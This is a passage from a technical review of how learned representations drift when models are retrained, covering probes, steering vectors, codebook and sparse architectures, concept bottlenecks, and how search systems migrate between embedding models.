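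Retraining the language model changes the hidden states as well as the tools that read them. Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of Pythia-160M and found that even the best linear map left a mismatch between them, which is evidence of relational drift. The mismatch doesn't show which concepts moved or whether the movement would change an answer.

An engineer who compares autoencoders from two separately trained models needs to know how much autoencoders differ when trained on the same model. If two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model share 42% of their latents, a 42% overlap between autoencoders from separately trained models would not indicate any additional change. Likewise, agreement between word neighbours from an old and a new corpus means little unless it is compared with the agreement between two runs on the old corpus.

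### What fine-tuning does to saved directions

Fine-tuning starts from the old weights, so saved directions are more likely to remain useful. Wendlandt and colleagues studied how word2vec vectors change when a small network learns to label words by part of speech. The network either kept the vectors fixed or adjusted them during training. When it adjusted them, words whose vectors had been less stable across seeds generally moved further. Some of this movement was useful, since the network labelled 95.5% of words correctly with adjustable vectors and 85.0% with fixed ones. Freezing the vectors therefore preserved old comparisons but lowered accuracy.

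The measurement used the cosine between each word's original and adjusted vectors, so it does not separate coordinate drift from relational drift. Rotating all the vectors together could give the same average cosine as moving each one independently.

A probe can keep working after some changes to hidden states and fail after others of the same size. For example, a probe for "written in French" with direction (0.6, 0.8) gives a reading of 5 on the hidden state (11, −2). If fine-tuning adds (2.4, −1.8) to the state, the reading stays at 5 because the change is orthogonal to the probe's direction. If it adds (1.8, 2.4), which has the same length, the reading rises to 8. If the states for all texts shift by this second amount, raising the probe's threshold by 3 restores its old decisions. If only some shift, there may be no single threshold that restores them all.

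The total change in a model's hidden states is a poor guide to whether a particular probe still works. In their continual-learning experiments, Si and Qin found stable answers despite large changes in hidden states. A direct test is to apply the old probe to the fine-tuned model and compare it with a probe trained on the new hidden states. If the new probe works much better, the concept is still readable but the old probe's direction or threshold is out of date.

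Reusing an autoencoder without such a test can make a result hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of concept detectors that applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to the instruction-tuned version, because no matching autoencoder was available. The autoencoder's latents performed worse than simpler detectors, but at this model size, some of the shortfall could come from the change of model rather than the method.

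Researchers have also trained autoencoders called crosscoders on two models together, hoping to separate shared latents from those exclusive to one model. Crosscoders appeared to find exclusive latents, but Shi and colleagues report that later work traced some of these to the training objective. Nobody estimated what fraction were artefacts. Crosscoders trained with a revised objective still found the expected difference in behaviour, so they can detect real changes, but a latent's absence from one model is not enough evidence that fine-tuning created or deleted a concept.

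Steering directions also need a baseline. Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states to push its output towards a concept or behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors from seven types of prompt in one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly overall. A low cosine between steering vectors from before and after fine-tuning could therefore come from a change in the prompts, even without drift in the model. The comparison has to use the same examples and method both times.

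### Moving a concept to a different model

When engineers replace a model with one of a different design, they usually need a map between the two spaces to carry over the old directions. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that separately trained models are converging on a shared representation of the world. If so, much of the difference between two models should be coordinate drift.

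Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for two concepts, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. They used three models from different companies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For each pair of models, they ran 12,800 neutral texts through both and fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from one model's hidden states to the other's. They did not use concept labels to fit the map.

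Probes and steering directions must be converted differently for use in a retrained model. Suppose the new model represents everything as the old one did, but with the first coordinate doubled. A steering step of (1, 1) then becomes (2, 1), because the same change is now twice as large along the first axis. A probe with weights (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because it must halve the first coordinate to give its old reading. On the old state (1, 1), the probe gave 2. That state is (2, 1) in the new model, where the converted probe also gives 2, but a probe converted like a steering step would give 5.

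Sadeghi and Becker scored a probe by how often it ranked a random example of the concept above a random counterexample, so guessing scores 50%. The target models' own probes scored 96 to 98%. Across the six directions of transfer and two concepts, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probes' margin above chance. For a target probe at 97%, that is a score of about 88 to 93%.

The steering direction moved to the target model was the difference between a concept's average hidden state and the average without it. It kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own direction. In 11 of 12 cases, this was a smaller share than the corresponding probe kept. The same tendency appeared for a third concept, whether the model could reach a correct answer to a question. Moved probes kept 89 to 96% of their score above chance, while moved steering directions had 30 to 79% of the effect of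 the target's own direction on uncertain errors.

The gap between probing and steering is less certain than these ranges may suggest. Differences between probes look smaller when scores are close to 100%. On a scale that corrects for this, moved probes for truth and sentiment kept 65 to 79%, and they beat steering in 9 of 12 cases. By the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, nine cases were inconclusive. The twelve cases also reuse the same three models, so they are not independent.

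The moved probes succeeded, so a substantial part of the difference for these concepts is coordinate drift. The maps fitted the rest of the hidden states less well, explaining 48 to 70% of the variance on neutral texts and 13 to 47% on the texts about truth and sentiment. The unexplained variance could include relational drift, but it could also come from too little data to fit the maps or from information that only one model represents. Errors in the maps may also account for some of the lost steering effect.

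These results support a limited form of convergence. The hidden states of two models can be similar enough for a probe to distinguish positive from negative reviews, even if they differ in other ways. Losing 10 or 20% of the score above chance may be acceptable when exploring a new model, but it could be too large a loss for a safety monitor that has to catch rare cases.

Sadeghi and Becker also found that, within one model, no single direction for a concept is best for every purpose. For truth, the direction that worked best as a probe steered the model only 21 to 64% as strongly as the difference between averages did, when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. Comparing a probe from before retraining with a steering vector from afterwards would therefore make a difference in purpose look like a change in the concept.

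### Interference that recurs across models

If unrelated concepts overlapped only by chance, the overlap should occur between different pairs in different models. In *Signal in the Noise* (ICLR 2026), Gong, Lai and colleagues report that some patterns of interference recur across architectures and training regimes. They looked for pairs of autoencoder features that had clearly different meanings but whose directions interfered strongly. In one example, they steer a model along a "Beethoven" direction while it completes a sentence about trying a new recipe.

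They found that such pairs could influence models other than the one in which they were discovered. This is evidence that the relation between the paired concepts survives a change of model, and therefore evidence against relational drift for those pairs. Interference can also be a security problem, because someone could use a seemingly unrelated concept to manipulate a model covertly. When shown the pairs, models usually failed to recognise any connection.

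The finding does not fit the simplest account of incidental overlap, in which random starting weights determine which features share a neuron. The models may have learned the same weak associations from similar text. Alternatively, the concepts may share a property that neither people nor the feature descriptions identify, much as the two best-known triggers of the cat-and-car neuron share a V shape. In either case, separate symbols for the two concepts would keep their names distinct, but a model that processes those symbols could still learn to associate them.

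## Models built with discrete or separated concepts

Some researchers build a list of concepts, or the separation between them, into the network instead of estimating a finished model's concepts. The table compares four such designs.

| Design | What the design forces on the network | Discrete | Concepts kept apart | Fixed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook layers | Chosen components output sums of a few numbered vectors | Yes | Partly | No |
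| Lngram v2 | Short codes select entries in a memory table | Only the codes | No | No |
| Concept bottleneck | Predictions pass through scores for named concepts | Only with rounded scores | In name | The names and training labels |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Most connections have a weight of zero | No | Largely, on simple tasks | No |

Researchers have also fitted codebooks to models that were already trained. These codebooks describe a model without changing what it computes, so they provide a different kind of evidence from models built with discrete concepts.

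### Codebook layers

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted codebooks into existing transformers and then trained the models further. A codebook, usually with 10,000 entries, follows each attention head, each MLP block (a layer's group of neurons), or both. The model compares the component's output with every entry by cosine similarity and replaces the output with the sum of the k closest entries. With the earlier codebook of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6), the vector (0.9, 0.1) still becomes (1, 0) if k is 1, but it becomes (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.6) if k is 2.

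Picking the closest entry stops the usual training method from working, because that method needs the error to change gradually. If the vector moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.91, 0.1), the model still picks (1, 0), so the error stays the same and doesn't show which adjustment would reduce it. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which ignores the picking step when calculating adjustments. Suppose the error would fall if the output (1, 0) moved by (−0.05, 0.02). The algorithm shifts the chosen entry to (0.95, 0.02) and leaves the other entries unchanged. It adjusts the earlier layers as though their output should move by the same amount, from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.12).

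Tamkin and colleagues added a second term to the training loss to keep the sum of the chosen entries close to the vector it replaces. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, so without this term the entries often grew in length until training became unstable.

The codebook sharply limits how much information can pass through. One entry out of 10,000 carries about 14 bits and eight entries carry 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 bits.

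To see what the entries represent, the researchers trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 numbered states, each of which can lead to ten others. A model without codebooks produced valid moves 97% of the time. Models with codebooks after every attention head and MLP block did so 64% of the time when k was 1 and 96% when k was 128.

The researchers studied the k = 1 model more closely. When an entry associated with a state was active, the machine was in that state 97% of the time. The best single neuron, set to detect the same share of cases, was right 71% of the time. Replacing the active MLP entries with those of another state made the model predict the other state's successors, so the entries affect the output. However, these results come from the version that lost a third of its accuracy.

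In later layers, different states often shared an entry, mostly when they had similar successors. Retraining on data with different transitions could therefore change which states share an entry, even if the 100 states stayed the same.

Codebooks reduced accuracy less in language models. A model with 410 million weights predicted the next token in Wikipedia articles correctly 50.5% of the time without codebooks and 46.7% with eight entries per attention head. A model with 160 million weights and no codebooks scored 46.8%. The codebooks also halved the speed of text generation, even with a fast search for the closest entries.

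The codebook entries made the language models convenient to steer. When the researchers replaced the active entries with ones linked to football, the share of generated texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 95%. However, these models had codebooks only after the attention heads, so unrestricted vectors could still carry information through the MLP blocks.

### Lngram v2

Zheng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lngram v2*, added a discrete memory to a network whose hidden states remain ordinary vectors. The memory stores common local patterns so the network does not have to compute them each time. In the version they analysed, the memory works in four steps.

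1. A learned linear map turns the hidden state into 128 groups of four numbers. Zheng and colleagues call each group a route.
2. The model keeps only whether each number is positive. This gives each route four bits, or a code from 0 to 15.
3. The model combines each code with those of the one or two preceding tokens on the same route. The result is an address in a table, from which the model retrieves a vector.
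4. The hidden state determines how much weight each retrieved vector receives, and the model can largely ignore them all. It adds the result to the hidden state.

For example, the numbers (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 2.0) give the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the code is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. If the preceding token has code 5, the two-token address is 5 + 16 × 13 = 213. If the first number falls from 0.3 to −0.1, the code becomes 12 and the address becomes 197, where the table may hold a very different vector.

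The straight-through estimator works badly here because it doesn't account for what the table holds at other addresses. Zheng and colleagues instead look up, for each bit, the vector that the opposite value would have retrieved. They use the difference between that vector and the one actually retrieved to decide whether to raise or lower the number that sets the bit. In one comparison, the validation loss was 2.86 with this method and 7.33 with the straight-through estimator.

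Unlike codebook layers, the memory improved performance. In a model with about 2 billion weights that processes images and text, the average score on ten tests rose from 47.3 to 47.9 over three seeds. In a 30-billion-weight model, it rose from 78.2 to 79.7. One smaller configuration took 6% longer to process a prompt of 1,024 tokens and 8% longer to generate each token. The codes supplement the hidden state rather than replace it, so the gain is weak evidence about how much performance a model would lose by using a discrete representation.

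Zheng and colleagues tested how much the codes convey by predicting an image's contents from its codes alone. For each of 3,000 test images, they found the ten reference images with the most similar codes and used those images' contents as the prediction. They did the same with the hidden states, and subtracted the score achievable from irrelevant clues such as an image's source.

| What the codes had to predict | Share kept, earlier memory layer | Share kept, later memory layer |
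|---|---|---|
| Concepts mentioned in the caption | 82% | 71% |
| Objects in one region of the image | 84% | 66% |
| Objects anywhere in the image | 84% | 74% |

These shares are high for a 512-bit code, since the hidden state has 2,048 numbers. They are relative to what the same nearest-neighbour method could recover from the hidden states, and a better method might recover more from the hidden states.

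Single codes are much less informative. When route 75 in the earlier layer had code 10, a giraffe was present 21.7% of the time, compared with an expected 2.4%, so the code is strongly associated with giraffes but usually appears without one. Using all 128 routes at least doubled the score of the most informative single route, even when the researchers picked that route separately for each image and concept. So although the codes are discrete, they spread each concept over many routes, and each route contributes to many concepts.

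Codes 9 and 11 on the same route were associated with horses and zebras. In binary, 9, 10 and 11 are 1001, 1010 and 1011, so the codes for the three animals share their first two bits out of four. Zheng and colleagues chose this example as an illustration, so it does not show how often related concepts share bits.

*Discrete approach to machine learning* (Kashitsyn and Shabanov, 2025) describes another code in which concepts share parts. Each concept is represented by a random set of active bits, and no single bit has a meaning of its own. Choosing 12 bits out of 128 gives about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ codes, and two random codes share about one bit on average. As with Kanerva's bit strings, merging more concepts into one description adds interference, in this case false detections of absent concepts.

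### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first scores the input on each concept in a list that people have chosen, then predicts the answer from those scores alone. A model that identifies birds might score "red beak" and "black wings" before naming the species. People can inspect the scores and correct any that are wrong. The concept names and labelled training examples come from outside the model, whereas a model learns its codebook entries during training.

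The scores can still carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose two bird species have the same listed features, including a red beak. Someone who knew only those features would have to guess between the species. But the model might score "red beak" at 0.97 for one and 0.91 for the other, and use the difference to tell them apart.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. If the model identifies 90% of the birds in the example correctly and the best such predictor identifies 50%, the leakage is 40 percentage points. The example also shows why human corrections can reduce accuracy. Both birds have red beaks, so a person might correct both scores to 1, which would erase the difference the model was using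 to tell the birds apart.

This measure can miss leakage in a model that also makes other mistakes. A model with 70% accuracy and a limit of 75% shows no leakage, even if some of its right answers depend on hidden information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a more detailed test. It ranks the concepts from least to most related to the answer, then trains one simple classifier on the true values of the least related concepts and another on the model's scores for them. If the model's scores predict the answer better, they contain extra information. In one of the paper's examples, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male".

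Rounding each score to yes or no leaves much less room for leakage. In the bird example, 0.97 and 0.91 both become 1. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes rounding as an improvised limit on information. A rounded score can still leak if the model gets "young" wrong whenever that helps the final prediction, but such errors are easier to find by checking the concepts' accuracy. The paper also discusses models that represent each concept with a vector instead of a single score. These were meant to be more accurate without being harder to interpret, but they tend to leak more.

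Leakage can also hide a change in what a concept means, because the name "young" can stay on the concept list through every retraining while its score encodes a team name in one version and something else in the next.

Researchers have also built concept bottleneck language models, including one for protein design by Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues that *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) cites. Proteins have measurable properties that can serve as concepts. A list of concepts for general text would be much harder to write, because it would have to separate almost any two contexts that lead to different words, whereas a bird classifier's list only has to separate the species. If the list is incomplete, either the model predicts less well or training favors leakage.

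Some concept bottleneck models have a side channel, an extra path by which information outside the concept list reaches the prediction. These models can legitimately be more accurate than the concepts alone would allow, but the named concepts no longer account for the whole prediction.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted a network's connections without naming its concepts. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many coordinates of the hidden state.

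The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components and connections, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other component held at its average value. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the rest of the network had no good substitute for it.

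The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records its type. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It counts opening brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the tokens so far, then compares the average with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 4 tokens give an average of 0.5, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Similarly capable dense models made the same error.

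The bracket circuit also shows that separated concepts need not be discrete. The strength of one coordinate of the hidden state represents nesting depth, so a yes-or-no symbol could not replace that coordinate.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but raised the loss. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

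Some overlap remained in circuits for harder tasks, where some concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models were too narrow to avoid it.

The 20 tasks were simple by design. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead tested single weights on ordinary text or code. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule to identify those places. To pass, the rule had to meet two thresholds: restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to repair at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to repair at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text and apply to no more than half of all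 positions.

By this test, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of the OpenAI models had a reliable description, as did 9.6% in a sparse model trained on children's stories. The figure was 1.5% for a dense model with the same design as the story model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training makes a large difference, but most of the weights it leaves nonzero still have no short description that passes the test. About a quarter of the weights with the greatest effect on the loss had one.

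Models sometimes need extra components to combine interpretable parts. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs needed a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". In one sparse model, the circuits for combined proofs included components that the single-rule circuits lacked. Disabling these components lowered accuracy on combined proofs but left it largely intact on single-rule ones.

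### Codebooks fitted to a finished model

Researchers can also use a codebook to analyse an existing model. They freeze the model, collect its hidden states and learn a codebook of vectors that summarises them. The model never uses the codebook, so its accuracy does not change.

When Tamkin and colleagues froze a 410-million-parameter language model and trained only the inserted codebooks, its accuracy was 31%, compared with 46% when they also trained the model's weights. The original hidden states evidently did not fall into a few groups that preserved all the information the later layers needed.

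In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) fitted codebooks to the last layers of four language models. Each entry moves towards a running average of the vectors assigned to it, and the method restarts entries that go unused for too long. To test an entry, they removed its direction from the model's hidden state and measured the change in the model's confidence. On film reviews, the change was 0.49 for RoBERTa and 0.06 for Llama 2. With k-means, a standard clustering method, the changes were 0.50 and 0.02. The codebook's clearest advantage was that it used less memory, 2.5 gigabytes for 500,000 tokens compared with 17.5 for k-means.

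*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that uses each codebook entry to help predict the hidden state of a later layer. In its best result, removing the chosen direction cut a classifier's accuracy on film reviews by 93%, to about 6%. A simpler codebook for one layer cut it by 92.8%. On Llama 2, the cross-layer method cut accuracy by 13%, slightly less than clustering did.

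The reviews are either positive or negative, so a classifier with no information would be right about half the time. The 6% accuracy is far below that, and reversing the classifier's answers would make it 94% accurate. Removing the direction therefore flipped the classifier's decisions without erasing the information about sentiment. The entry's direction clearly matters to the classifier, but it does not contain the whole concept.

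In some models, a small codebook captures very little. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, fitted a codebook of eight entries to V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video, and compared pairs of action categories. The entries gave 0.04 to 0.12 bits of information about a clip's category. Liu reports this as 1.2 to 3.9% of the three bits that eight entries can carry. But identifying one of two equally common categories takes only one bit, so the entries gave 4 to 12% of the information needed. The differences between categories were statistically significant, but the categories mostly used the same entries in different proportions.

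### Whether an entry survives retraining

None of the main experiments in these studies matches concepts between separately trained copies of a model. The studies show that networks can work with discrete or separated concepts, but not that those concepts stay the same when a model is retrained.

Several studies came close to testing whether retraining produces the same codes. Yu and colleagues ran their method with three seeds because it is sensitive to its starting values, and the scores varied little. Similar scores do not establish that the codebook entries matched, though, because codebooks that group items differently can be equally accurate. Zheng and colleagues also trained three copies of their smaller model with different seeds, but they compared the copies' test scores and not their codes.

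The most relevant measurements come from successive saved versions of a single Lngram v2 training run. Zheng and colleagues gave each version the same 48 images and checked whether the codes in the later memory layer changed. They tested an established model and one newly assembled from separate image and language models that were still adapting to each other.

| Codes for image tokens, later memory layer | Established model | Newly assembled model |
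|---|---|---|
| Same code, each version's own coding rule | 88% | 71% |
| Same three-token address, own coding rule | 70% | 38% |
| Same code, one fixed coding rule | 92% | 77% |
| Same three-token address, fixed coding rule | 79% | 48% |

An address stays the same only if all three of its codes do, so small changes add up. The last two rows are the most relevant to the case for symbols. Every version used the same rule to turn hidden states into codes, but the codes still changed because the hidden states had moved. Stable codes therefore depend on stable vectors in this design. The memory also helped the newly assembled model less, raising its average score by 0.2 points after 40 billion tokens of training, compared with 0.7 points after 5 billion for the established model. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend adding the memory only once the hidden states have settled.

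A direct test could start with the artificial finite-state machine of Tamkin and colleagues, because its 100 states are known. Researchers would train many copies of the codebook model, changing only the seed in some and only the data in others. They would also fine-tune some existing copies and build models with a different design, then compare them all.

1. Run the same sequences through every copy and pair the entries of two copies by the tokens they share, to undo any renumbering.
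2. Measure how many tokens still fall into matching entries, and subtract the agreement expected by chance. In Lngram v2, the most common code on a route covers about 31% of tokens, so two unrelated sets of codes could agree on about 10% of tokens through that code alone.
3. Switch on matched entries in both copies and check whether the predictions change in the same way. Two entries can respond to the same inputs but have different effects.
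4. Repeat the procedure with sparse autoencoders on ordinary copies of the model, and with networks that have random weights.

Random networks are a useful control because an unselective test would find matches in them too. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a trained GPT-2 differed from a random one over a wide range of cosine thresholds for a match. A codebook experiment should vary its own criteria in the same way.

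Comparisons between models also have to account for tied scores. Sheng and Fu compared circuits in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights at zero. The overlap between groups of connections was low and sometimes close to chance. The overlap between the ten highest-scoring attention heads looked high, but it fell sharply when the researchers broke ties at random. If 20 heads have equal scores in both models and a program always takes the first ten by number, the models will agree on all ten, while random choices would agree on only about five.

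Researchers could test the symbolic proposal most directly by publishing the codebook, freezing its entries and retraining everything else. Entry 12 would then be the same vector in every copy, but it might represent state 40 in one copy and state 73 in another. In that case, the fixed list would have kept the symbol but not its meaning. If entry 12 still represented state 40 in every copy, freezing a learned codebook could be an easy way to keep concepts stable. Träuble and colleagues froze the keys in their key-value bottleneck, but they also froze the encoder, so their results do not show whether meanings would stay the same when the encoder is retrained.

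### What a built model can show

Measurements of an ordinary model leave a remainder, such as the variance that a sparse autoencoder does not explain. A model built with discrete or separated concepts can be designed to limit this remainder. If the output of every attention head and MLP block passes through a codebook, the active entries are a complete record of what those parts added to the hidden state. Completeness is no longer guaranteed if any path is unrestricted, such as the MLP blocks in the codebook language models or the side channel in a concept bottleneck.

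Measurements of GPT-2 can show how much its concepts overlap, but finding out whether a network could do the same work with less overlap requires building one. The sparse transformers show that this is possible for simple Python tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the computation. Better methods may reduce that figure, so it is an upper limit on the computation that separation requires.

Building a model with separated concepts is not enough to establish that ordinary models work the same way. Gao and colleagues began to address this by training a sparse model together with "bridges", maps that translate between its hidden states and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit to the signal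 for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

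## Replacing the embedding model in a search system

Companies that run search and recommendation systems regularly replace their models and must keep the service working while they do. Their measurements show how much drift matters in practice and what it takes to repair.

A vector database stores each document's number and embedding. To search, it compares the stored embeddings with the query's embedding, which comes from the same model. Comparing a query with every document would be slow in a large collection, so many databases use an index called HNSW. *Standardized Tolerance for Adaptive Reuse and Repair* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a layered graph that links each document to some of its near neighbours. A search starts at a fixed entry point and keeps moving to a linked document closer to the query. The upper layers hold few documents and allow long jumps, while the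 bottom layer holds them all.

A query vector from a new model cannot be used to search documents that the old model encoded. If both models' vectors have the same number of dimensions, the database computes scores without reporting an error, but the scores are meaningless. For example, after the 90-degree rotation described earlier, a search for "car" would return "cat".

### Encoding everything again

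The most reliable remedy is to re-encode every document with the new model, which engineers call backfilling. The operator builds a second index while the old one keeps serving queries, then switches to the new one. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) estimates that on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU), encoding a million items takes half an hour to an hour and encoding a billion takes three to six weeks. Until the switch, the operator has to store both indexes and add every new document to each.

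The new index can reuse links from the old one. Ma and colleagues put new vectors for a million passages into the old graph without changing its links. Searches then found 75.5 to 99.4% of the true nearest neighbours, depending on the old model, compared with 99.8% for a newly built graph. Their full method keeps the links whose length has not grown much relative to the document's other links, and searches for replacements for the rest. Across 240 changes between 16 models, it built the index a median of 16.7 times faster and lost a median of one percentage point of recall.

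Many neighbourhoods therefore survive a change of model, at least roughly. The evidence is indirect, because a link only has to lead a search in the right direction. The method also needs all the new vectors before it starts, so it doesn't reduce the encoding work.

### Training the new model to fit the old vectors

In backward-compatible training, engineers add a term to the new model's loss that rewards it for producing vectors that work with the old database, so the old documents don't have to be re-embedded. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (Byun, 2026) lists two drawbacks: the operator has to train or fine-tune the new model, which is expensive and is impossible if the model is available only through a company's API, and the extra term can make the new model worse at telling items apart.

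If a search system keeps its old document vectors and the old model gave two documents the same vector, no query encoder can rank one above the other, because every query scores them equally. Forward-compatible training converts the stored vectors to suit the new model. It has the same limit if it uses only the old vectors, because identical vectors remain identical after conversion. The first such method also used features from a separate model, which can distinguish these documents but, as Byun notes, are often unavailable.

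### Learning a map between the models

Drift-Adapter leaves both models alone and converts each new query into the old space. Vejendla encodes a sample of the stored documents with the new model and trains a map g to minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖g(bⱼ) − aⱼ‖²

where aⱼ is document j's old vector, bⱼ is its new one, and n is the number of documents in the sample, usually 20,000 out of a million. The map can be a rotation found by Procrustes alignment, a simplified linear map with a shift, or a small neural network. Converting a query takes less than 10 millionths of a second.

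In the main experiment on text, Vejendla replaced a small model, MiniLM, with a larger one, MPNet, on three collections of a million items. The rotation kept 95 to 97% of the recall that full re-encoding would give, and the small network kept 98 to 99%. When the old model was GloVe, a much older method, the network kept only 71.5%. Vejendla also built a collection in which half the categories had drifted in a simple way and half in a complicated one. A single map kept 85% of the recall on this collection, while separate maps for the two halves kept 94%.

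The claimed saving of more than a hundredfold is uncertain. Vejendla gives about 100 GPU-hours in one table for re-encoding and indexing a million items, but an hour or less in another for the encoding alone. In the second table, training the map takes one or two minutes, so the saving is 15- to 60-fold. It would be far larger for a billion items, because the training sample does not have to grow with the collection.

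If the map reduced the loss to zero for queries as well as documents, every converted query would equal the old model's query vector, and the search would return exactly what it returned before the upgrade. Any improvement therefore has to come from the map's remaining error. Byun similarly argues that matching weaker old vectors can destroy what the new model has learned. Byun's map therefore has extra loss terms that preserve the distances and angles between the new vectors, and it outperformed plainer maps in tests on images, text and video.

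### What the new model loses in the old space

*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared maps with the old model as well as the new one. The tests used a million web passages from the MS MARCO collection and 3,490 queries for which people had marked the relevant passages. Recall is the share of these relevant passages that appear in the top ten results. The table shows the best result from five kinds of map, each trained on three sets of examples.

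| Old model → new model | Recall, old model | Recall, new model | Recall, new queries mapped to old vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM → bge-base | 83.4% | 88.1% | 56.2% |
| bge-small → bge-base | 86.5% | 88.1% | 68.5% |
| MiniLM → Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 90.7% | 66.9% |
| bge-base → Qwen3 8B | 88.1% | 90.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B → Qwen3 8B | 86.5% | 90.7% | 86.9% |

In the first row, installing the map would make the service much worse than keeping the old model. Of the 15 pairs tested, only the two Qwen3 models did better with a map than with the old model, and the gain was about a tenth of the improvement the new model offered. On the 12 pairs where the new model was better, the old one already had 92 to 99% of its recall, so a map that keeps 95% of the new model's recall can still be worse than the old model.

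These results are hard to reconcile with Vejendla's. The two papers use different measures, but high scores should be harder to reach on Vejendla's, which counts the new model's own top ten as the right answers. For MiniLM and bge-base, Zhao and colleagues found that 21.5% of the new model's top ten were missing even from the old model's top 50, so a map that reproduced the old query vectors perfectly would score below 79% on Vejendla's measure. Vejendla's queries were documents of the same kind as those in the database, which may have made the task easier.

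Vejendla's baseline is also puzzling. Unconverted MPNet queries reached 59 to 72% of full recall on MiniLM documents. The standard versions of these models produce vectors of 768 and 384 numbers respectively, and Vejendla does not explain how the two were compared. Zhao and colleagues got 95 to 99% from the best maps on three of their pairs, so such figures are possible, but they are a poor guide to what operators should expect.

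The failures also show that the drift is more than a rotation. A rotation fitted bge-base and e5-base better than any other pair, but the remaining error was 56% as large as the old vectors.

### Postponing the bill

Zhao and colleagues count only the documents that the new model encodes, because the other steps take far less compute per call. To retire the old index, the operator must eventually encode the whole collection with the new model, whichever method is used. Reusing the old index changes only when that encoding happens and how good the search results are in the meantime.

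The method that did best in most of their tests, window re-ranking, works as follows.

1. The old model encodes the query, and the old index nominates a fixed number of candidates, such as 50.
2. The new model encodes the query and any candidates it has not yet encoded.
3. The system ranks the candidates by their new vectors and returns the top ten.
4. A background process encodes the remaining documents.

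If N is the number of documents, K the number of candidates per query and m the number of queries so far, the queries have on average caused the encoding of at most this share of the collection:

1 − (1 − K/N)ᵐ

With ten documents and two candidates per query, the share is 20% after one query and at most 36% after two. It is lower when queries have candidates in common. For the 6,980 MS MARCO queries with 50 candidates each, the formula gives 29.5%, and the actual share was 25 to 26%. An operator can predict the actual share closely, before encoding anything, by running a list of past queries through the old index and counting how many different documents it returns as candidates.

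In the upgrade from MiniLM to bge-base, window re-ranking had encoded 26.4% of the passages by the time the test queries had run, and its recall was within 0.3 percentage points of the new model's. A plain rebuild had encoded 3% by then and was still serving the old model's results, with recall 4.7 points lower. On the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the same queries required encoding only 3.75% of the passages. Window re-ranking makes users wait, since encoding 50 candidates took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one GPU, and longer when the background process was busy.

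The conclusion that reuse never avoids re-encoding follows from requiring the migration to finish. Vejendla likewise describes the work as deferred. An operator who kept both indexes indefinitely could avoid re-encoding documents that nobody searches for, and those might be most of a large collection, but Zhao and colleagues do not study that case. They tested English text and Python code without live traffic, and mostly assumed that all queries were equally common. The best strategy sometimes changed when a few queries were much more common than the rest. On the code collection, the candidates covered every document, so no re-encoding could be postponed.

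### Semantic IDs

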